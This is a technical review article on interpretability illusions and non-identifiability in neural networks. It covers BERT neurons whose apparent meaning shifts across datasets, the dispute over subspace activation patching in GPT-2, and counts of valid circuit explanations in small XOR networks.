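# Interpretability illusions, non-identifiability and the search for ground truth in neural networks

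## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset (2021)

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Training automatically adjusts the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine a network's behaviour. Nobody writes down the network's algorithm, so researchers have to infer it by examining the network's insides. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes the test its proponents used to support it but, according to critics, misdescribes the network. A related difficulty is non-identifiability, where several explanations pass the same test and it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Both difficulties raise the question of ground truth, which is the explanation researchers should treat as correct when they judge the others.

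Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads move information between token positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the numbers into a much wider layer of neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream. The numbers that any part of the model produces while processing one input are called its activations.

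A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

A researcher can test such an account by changing the activations and observing the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain how activation patching does this with three runs of a model. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the answer. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation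 with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for telling the landmarks apart. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that restoring "Paris" in this way shows that the activation is sufficient for the answer. Copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run shows that the original activation is necessary if the model stops answering "Paris", and neither result implies the other.

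A finished explanation identifies where in the network a computation happens and what algorithm runs there. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, treat these as separate stages of research and note that the second has had less attention. Even the location researchers find depends on the test they use. Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known search for the layers where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts. When they corrupted the landmark's name in the prompt with random noise, patching the MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark's name, the peak barely stood out, and the noise method's peak was two to five times as high. The plots don't show which result is correct, so a researcher needs a separate standard to judge them.

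### Neuron 221

The same need arises for the simplest kind of explanation, a short description of what one neuron responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this need in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Using a common method, they gave the model a large set of sentences, picked a neuron, and read the sentences that activated it most.

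In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. This suggested that the neuron responded to song titles, or perhaps to that form of question. When the same unmodified model was run on passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with dates: a football club's stadium talks in June 2006, an RAF pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940, a record contract for Queen in August 2010. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences had characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set looked coherent, and a researcher who had stopped after any one of them would have had a confident description of the neuron.

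To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues assembled 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They ran the sentences through BERT-base. They took each sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, from the final-layer state of a marker token that BERT places at the start of every input. That state has 768 numbers, and they treated each one as a neuron. For comparison, they also drew random directions in the same space and ranked sentences by their dot product with each direction.

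Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set.

| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
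| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

When the researchers grouped equivalent notes by hand, they counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, so neuron 221 was not unusual in having more than one.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 91% for 20 neurons out of 25, and from roughly 5% to 31% for 4 random sets out of 29. The gap between top-activating and random sentences therefore holds despite the small samples, while there is no gap between neurons and random directions.

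That second comparison is a stronger objection to the method than the example of neuron 221. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a randomly drawn direction, yet people found readable patterns for such directions just as often. So a convincing description of a direction is no evidence that the direction is a unit of the network's computation.

How far this applies depends on what "neuron" means. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) notes that some researchers use the word for any coordinate of a hidden state, and others only for the units inside an MLP layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the broad sense. Barez and colleagues explain that the non-linear function in an MLP layer acts on each unit separately, which gives those units a special status, while no operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. One would therefore expect such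 coordinates to do about as well as random directions. The units inside BERT's MLP layers might have done better, but the 2021 experiment did not test them.

### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three reasons why one direction could yield several unrelated but coherent patterns. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of the embedding space. A simple linear classifier could tell from a sentence's embedding, with high accuracy, which of the four corpora it came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus, and have no particular reason to resemble one another across corpora.

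This explains why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. For the second question, the researchers pointed to local coherence, meaning that sentences close together in BERT's embedding space tend to be similar. If the ten highest-scoring sentences for a direction happen to be close together, they will share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it.

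They tested the idea with a locality score. For each top-activating sentence they computed its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the full space, and made a histogram of the results. A second histogram held the dot products among the top-activating sentences themselves. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the heights of the two histograms in bin $k$, the score is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

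$$L=\frac{\sum_k \min(a_k,b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k,b_k)}$$

The score is 1 when the histograms coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. As predicted, directions in which annotators had seen a pattern scored higher on average (0.026) than those in which they had seen none (0.010, p = 0.0004). But both averages are very low, and within single corpora the result is clear for Quora and the novels (p = 0.009 and 0.014) but doubtful for the two Wikipedia collections (p = 0.090 and 0.064). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry, though it would be safer to say "partly".

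The researchers also tested whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. The apparent meaning of several neurons came from nested quotation marks, which also appear in the three song questions for neuron 221. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and when they removed 10%.

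The last cause is the annotators, since people see patterns readily, and some more readily than others. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Even if nearby sentences resemble each other everywhere, a direction might still have a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues used geometry to distinguish three kinds of concept. A local concept is only a cluster, so sentences about mathematics, say, sit together but don't become steadily more common in any direction. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has a direction that does this only within the region where one corpus lies.

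To look for these, they used word counts as a rough proxy for concepts, taking 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted each token in each group. A neuron-token pair is monotonic if the count rises, or falls, through all five groups. Two of the 120 possible orderings of five groups do this, so about 1.7% of pairs would be monotonic by chance.

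Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs were monotonic, far above chance. The share fell to 7% to 11% for two corpora at once, 3% to 4% for three, and 1.9% for all four.

The 1.9% of pairs that were monotonic in all four corpora is far more than chance would produce. The chance rate of 1.7% applies to a single corpus, and only about one pair in 13 million would be monotonic in all four by chance. A more demanding baseline multiplies the four observed rates together, which gives 0.5% if a neuron's behavior in one corpus is independent of its behavior in the others. The observed figure is nearly four times that. With 768 neurons and 915 tokens, it amounts to some 13,000 pairs.

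The tokens involved are mostly ordinary. The quotation mark comes first, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was", though "god" is also in the top twenty. This hints that BERT's global directions have more to do with grammar and sentence type than with the topics annotators wrote down, but the evidence is weak because a token is a crude stand-in for a concept.

### What follows for correct descriptions

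Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that meaningful global directions exist, so their experiment shows that top sentences from one dataset are poor evidence for a description, not that no correct description exists. Neuron 221 may respond to some broader property that song questions, dated events and briefcases share and that nobody spotted. Its correct description may instead be a list of conditions, one for each region of the space. Or the neuron may not be a unit worth describing at all, which the result for random directions makes quite plausible. Reading more top-ten lists would quickly expose a description that was too narrow, but it would not settle which of these possibilities is right.

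*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes these illusions partly to the choice of corpus and partly to the habit of looking only at inputs with high activations. Such a check shows whether the sentences that activate a neuron fit the description, but it misses sentences that fit the description and leave the neuron inactive. Nobody counted the Quora questions about songs that failed to activate neuron 221, and a large number of them would have refuted the song-title description without any evidence from Wikipedia. This explanation seems right, and it is encouraging because it means that better scoring on one corpus would catch some illusions. It would not catch a dataset-level concept, which by definition passes every check inside its own corpus.

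The study also covers only one model and one way of turning a sentence into numbers, with fewer than a hundred annotated sets. The researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there too, but they didn't analyze those layers fully.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in explanations that involve no human reading. They trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets, then simplified the attention computation by compressing its internal vectors to a few dimensions, as researchers often do before interpreting a model. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. An explanation of the simplified model would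 therefore have described the original accurately on familiar structures but mispredicted its behavior on new ones.

### Later tests on several datasets

The 2021 procedure is now automatic. A language model reads the top examples and writes the description, typically for features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the nearest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took such features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They had Google's Gemini Flash describe each feature from its activating examples and then score the description, using examples from general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features.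 Across corpora, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 over four scoring methods and both models, on a scale where anything below 0.5 is poor.

Some individual cases resemble neuron 221. One Pythia feature was described as concerning products and services on the Pile and C4, two corpora of general web text. On computer code, the description was comments in assembly language, and on Wikipedia it was "Disclosures, revelations, or directives". The score for predicting activations from the description was 0.81 on the Pile but only 0.44 on Wikipedia. Another feature was described in terms of bacteria and disease on three corpora and computer viruses on code, yet its scores stayed fairly high throughout. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it captures a broader idea of "virus" or "infection". In this case the differing descriptions led to a more general one, as one would hope if a correct description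 exists.

Some of the low agreement between corpora comes from noise in the scoring rather than a change in what a feature means. A feature may score differently on code because it really is specific to one kind of text, but that explanation is weak for the poor agreement between two general web corpora. Scores could be just as unstable across fresh samples from a single corpus. One feature's score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 over five draws, although its description stayed practically the same (algebraic equations and variable assignments).

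Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, held the meaning of the text fixed to avoid the problem of differing subject matter. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne selected features of Google's Gemma-3-27B that activated on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, kept those whose published labels named a topic, and counted how often they failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence. At the deepest layer tested, these features failed to activate on 7% of English rewordings, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of those in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" activated on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

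The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound. The gap between the two alphabets has no such bias, since the texts differ only by a fixed conversion of letters. In a manual check of some of the missed features, the labels were largely accurate on the features' own top examples. They described a real regularity but not its limits. Karne acknowledges that a more general feature may activate in place of the missing one. In that case, the model has not lost the content, and the only problem is that the label is too broad.

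All these studies observe activations without changing them. Patching would add evidence about whether the model uses a feature, but the results would still depend on the data. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result applies only to the prompts used to produce it. Swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can locate components that respond differently to the two leaders. It will miss any component that only encodes that the answer should be a country, because that component behaves the same way on both prompts.

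## A patched direction that works through an unused pathway, and the dispute over calling it an illusion (2023–2024)

Patching can test whether a model uses a feature, but replacing a whole component is imprecise because researchers expect most features to be directions inside components. A more precise patch replaces the activation along one direction and keeps the rest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as a researcher predicted while working through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed the main method for finding such directions replied that it was not an illusion.

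Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}}=a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

The dot product $v\cdot a$ measures how far an activation $a$ extends along $v$. The patch swaps that number and leaves the part of $a$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

There are too many directions to try one by one, so researchers search with gradient descent. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "which name came first", and works out what the network should answer if one of them took its value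 from another prompt. DAS then learns a new set of coordinates for the activations, keeping the network's weights frozen, so that swapping one or a few coordinates makes the predicted answer as likely as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

### Combining a disconnected part with a dormant part

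A patch along $v$ can work only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ can affect the output. A direction that the model uses has both properties. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $v$ could also have both if it were the sum of two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. A disconnected direction varies with the input but cannot affect anything later in the network. A dormant direction could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. The disconnected part makes the prompts differ along $v$, and the patch then moves the activation along all of $v$, including the dormant part.

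Their toy network has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden values are $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $x$. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, although its output weight is 2. The third unit carries $x$ to the output.

Now take an input of 1 and patch in values from an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. But consider the mixed direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third unit altogether. The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along it, so the patch adds

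$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\,v=(2,2,0)$$

The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times2+1=5$ again. The third unit still holds the old value of 1, and the other 4 comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

### The eighth layer of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Anna and Tom met in the park, Tom handed a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. By their account, the model detects the repeated name and predicts the other one. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mostly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second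 in the opening clause. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

The MLP layer in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP layer, so it was a good place to look for a false positive. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for name order there, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

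Their main measure starts from the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds the model gives to the correct name over the repeated one. It averages about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the share of this lead that a patch removes:

$$\text{FLDD}=1-\frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

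An FLDD of 0% means no change, and an FLDD above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The share of answers that each patch flipped is in brackets.

| What the patch replaced | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
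| The null-space part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The null space of the MLP layer is the set of directions that its output weights map to zero. It covers at least three quarters of the layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions, because the output has only 768. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lies in the null space eliminated most of the patch's effect, which should not happen if the layer passes on name order along that direction. Replacing the entire MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

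The residual stream has no directions that every later component ignores, so for the comparison Makelov and colleagues used the directions that three name mover heads ignore. The patching results hardly depend on the part of the DAS direction that lies in this null space. The DAS direction is also close to the direction those heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads are the only heads that write different values along it for the two name orders. This is good evidence that DAS can find a direction the model uses.

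Makelov and colleagues then ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights, adding the effect of each patch to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. Because a random layer has learned nothing about names, finding such a direction is weak evidence of what layer 8 has learned. Similarly, annotators had found readable patterns along random directions in BERT.

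They expect the same wherever an MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's input weights pass on most of what the stream contains, so some hidden direction will vary with the feature. Its output weights can write in any direction of the stream, so some other hidden direction could alter the feature. Both can be true even if the layer takes no part in the task.

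They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the location the model gives for a landmark, and these too lost their effect without the null-space part. Such patches are closely related to ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer's output weights. This may explain why ROME can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

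### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions will be common in MLP layers. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions as facts about distributed representations, which are spread over many units. Natural activations vary along some directions and later weights ignore others, and there is no reason for the two sets to be at right angles. A direction that the model uses may therefore also have a sizeable null-space component.

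They also doubt that GPT-2 shows much of an effect to explain. Patching the MLP direction flipped only about 4% of answers, compared with an IIA of around 85% in their earlier work on another model, and they interpret the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that FLDD can be large even when a patch changes nothing in practice. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50%.

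The warning about FLDD is fair, but the example is very different from the actual case. Removing 46.7% of an average lead of 3.5 takes the odds from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one component. IIA is also a poor measure of components that share a job. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit. Judged by IIA, those two heads would have less to do with name order than the MLP layer does.

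Their criticism of the fact-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. DAS could therefore succeed by finding any direction that makes the model return one fixed answer, and this would not show how the model recalls locations in general. The IOI result does not have this weakness because the test sentences were new.

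### Recomputing the toy example

The most technical objection is to the null-space test itself. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is faithful to the computation. The full patch gives 5, but they found that the patch without its null-space part gives only 1.8. If the test rejects the one direction that is clearly faithful, its results on GPT-2 are weak evidence.

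Removing the null-space part of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), leaves its row-space part, $r=(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. The hidden values for the inputs 5 and 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a dot product of 0.8 with $r$. The patch therefore adds $0.8\,r=(0,\,0.32,\,0.16)$, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8.

But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and $r$ is only about 0.45 long. The formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, so this patch has a fifth of its proper strength. With $r$ scaled to unit length, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. The same calculation for the mixed direction gives a similar result.

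| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, unscaled | Row-space part, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixed direction | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does scale both parts to unit length, and that this would make the gap even larger. In the toy network, however, the rescaling removes the gap. Wu and colleagues may have put the rescaled vectors into their reply's simplified formula for the gap, which relies on the two parts adding up to the original direction, and they no longer do after rescaling.

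So the counterexample fails against the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it, but the test also cannot distinguish the toy network's third unit from the supposedly illusory direction, since it passes both. The toy network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and every direction that can affect the output has the same row-space part once it is scaled. In GPT-2 the row space has 768 dimensions, and the test can distinguish directions. Using a shorter vector also does not explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

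### Which parts of a network count as units

Makelov and colleagues concede that an explanation can be illusory only if there is a true one to compare it with, and that "a definition of a 'ground truth' mechanistic explanation is conceptually challenging". Their own toy network illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a researcher describes its hidden layer with three new axes, also at right angles to each other:

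$$d_1=\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2},\qquad d_2=\frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt6},\qquad d_3=\frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt3}$$

This does not change what the network computes. On the new axes the hidden values are $(x/\sqrt2,\,-\sqrt{3/2}\,x,\,0)$ and the output weights are $(\sqrt2,\,0,\,\sqrt3)$. The mixed direction is now the first axis, and it carries $x$ to the output by itself. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old third unit equals $-\tfrac{2}{\sqrt6}d_2+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}d_3$, so it is now the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant part, the same structure that made the mixed direction look suspicious. The two directions have swapped roles, and nothing in the network's computation favors either description.

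GPT-2 allows a similar redescription. Perhaps layer 8 contains two subspaces that both carry name order and whose effects normally cancel. Patching the whole layer would change both and have little effect, while patching one direction would change one without the other. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation should be rare and because it would be surprising if every MLP layer along the way were involved in a task that seems to need only a few components. Their case depends on the claim that heads and MLP layers are the right units of explanation because they appear to do different jobs. Heads do most of the moving and comparing of text within a prompt, and MLP layers are more involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. A redescription that mixed the two would be harder to understand.

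This is reasonable but partly circular, because much of the evidence that only a few components matter comes from patching whole components, which already treats them as the units. The random-weight experiment is a better argument because it doesn't depend on a theory of the true explanation. If DAS succeeds equally well in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in a trained layer cannot show that the layer computes name order, whether or not the result is called an illusion.

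Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which narrows the claim. The abstract attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to patching subspaces, and the introduction suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Its shorter discussion omits both the admission about ground truth and the defense of components as units, although Makelov and colleagues accept in a figure caption that anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces must treat the rotated toy network as identical to the original. Overfitting could plausibly explain the fact-recall directions, but not the layer 8 result, which held on new names and a new template. When Makelov and colleagues deliberately trained DAS on only two names, it overfit, but the directions it found still had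 little effect in layers where the full dataset yielded no working direction.

### Patches outside the normal range

Another way to settle the dispute is to check whether the network could have produced the patched activation on its own. Grant and colleagues, who include Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, tested three common kinds of intervention, including DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways, and they stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming.

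The toy network shows that distance from the natural hidden states cannot, by itself, identify the faithful patch. Those states all have the form $(t,0,t)$. The mixed patch ends at (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 from the nearest natural state, whereas the faithful patch, to the third unit, ends farther away at (1, 0, 5), a distance of about 2.8. Neither patch undermines a claim about the output, which is 5 in both cases. The difference between them matters only for a claim about which unit supplied the 5, and that claim again assumes that the units are the right parts to consider.

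Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same pattern in language models by planting hidden pathways, so that they knew the right answer in advance. They did this in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which patches depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful patches did.

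DAS was very prone to using these pathways. Pathways that drove individual neurons outside their usual range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. All these patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to search because no earlier component can bypass it. However, this does not stop a patch from activating a dormant pathway further on.

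To detect such cases without knowing the answer in advance, Liu and Chen reran each patch while holding later MLP neurons within the range they show on normal prompts with the same answer. If the decision no longer held, it had depended on abnormal activity. The test worked well for pathways that push single neurons out of range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

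Experiments with planted pathways cannot show how often the problem arises naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the ordinary kinds relied on out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using its original direction or the main directions of variation in Qwen, about 30% of its successful patches on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons. These patches may work through the wrong mechanism, but this cannot be confirmed because the correct mechanism is unknown.

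In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, DAS still found directions that worked on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when it could not use its original direction or the largest direction of variation. None of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen think the model's real signal probably extends over more than a few directions. If so, several directions can pass the patching test without using a hidden pathway.

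## Counting the valid explanations of a small network (2025)

Researchers can list and test every possible explanation of a network with a handful of units, which nobody can do for a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that tens of thousands of explanations of a single network could pass the field's tests. Only part of that number comes from how they counted.

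The concept of identifiability comes from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if, given its assumptions, only one setting of its parameters fits the data. Suppose that $y=(a+b)x$. We can estimate $a+b$ from data on $x$ and $y$, but not $a$ and $b$ separately, because $a=1$ and $b=4$ fit as well as $a=2$ and $b=3$. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead salmon responding to social scenes. The paper distinguishes two sources of the problem in neural networks. One is underspecification, where the observations are too weak to separate the candidate explanations, and the remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behavior, and researchers need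 more targeted interventions.

### Two ways to search

An explanation needs both an algorithm and a mapping that locates the algorithm's variables in the network, and researchers can start with either.

In a circuit-first search, they look for a part of the network that reproduces the behavior and then interpret it. The test for the circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. The test for the interpretation is consistency. Let $h$ be the activations that feed into a unit, $f_{\text{net}}$ the network's computation of that unit, $f_{\text{alg}}$ the corresponding step of the algorithm, and $\tau$ the mapping from activations to the algorithm's values. The mapping is consistent if

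$$\tau\big(f_{\text{net}}(h)\big)=f_{\text{alg}}\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm.

In an algorithm-first search, researchers propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network that could hold its variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one such method. A proposed match passes only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

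Two explanations are incompatible if they explain the same behavior using the same strategy but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as those between a brief and a detailed account of the same mechanism.

### The XOR network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into 0s and 1s. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two candidate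 algorithms. After they filtered out redundant mappings, 159 perfect ones remained, including some for each algorithm.

They also list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network of the same shape. The circuit uses two units in each hidden layer, and two of the interpretations disagree about every unit:

| Unit | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first unit | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 only if both inputs are 0 |
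| Layer 1, second unit | 1 only if both inputs are 0 | 1 unless both inputs are 1 |
| Layer 2, first unit | 1 if the inputs match | 1 only if both inputs are 1 |
| Layer 2, second unit | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 if the inputs differ |
| Output | Opposite of layer 2's first unit | Copy of layer 2's second unit |

Both interpretations give the right answer for all four inputs, and both are consistent with the activations.

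### Wider layers, more tasks and a larger network

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

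Incomplete training does not explain the result. Stopping at a much lower loss reduced the number of algorithms only modestly, and random networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations too. (Unlike the directions that DAS found in a random MLP layer, these are not false positives, since the network really does compute the gate.)

Giving a network more tasks had a larger effect. In networks with three units per layer, the number of valid explanations fell significantly as the number of gates they had to compute at once rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. Larger layers and more tasks are both features of language models, and the toy results cannot show which effect is stronger there.

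The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in images from the MNIST dataset. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, and the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. The full network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits if its first part has any. The whole first part counts as one, since it reproduces its own behavior, unless a circuit has to omit something. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pre-trained language models, where alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

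### How many are real rivals

Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal. Adding a connection that has no effect to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 circuits may be padded versions of others. They reply that preferring the sparsest circuit would not single out one explanation in their experiments, and that one extra unit is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

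Circuit size can also differ between networks that perform the same task, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 tracked with perfect accuracy whether the number of 1s so far was odd, which extends XOR to sequences. The smallest set of units that carried this variable, judged by a patching success rate above 90%, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The circuit therefore cannot be inferred from the behavior, though each network might still have a single smallest circuit.

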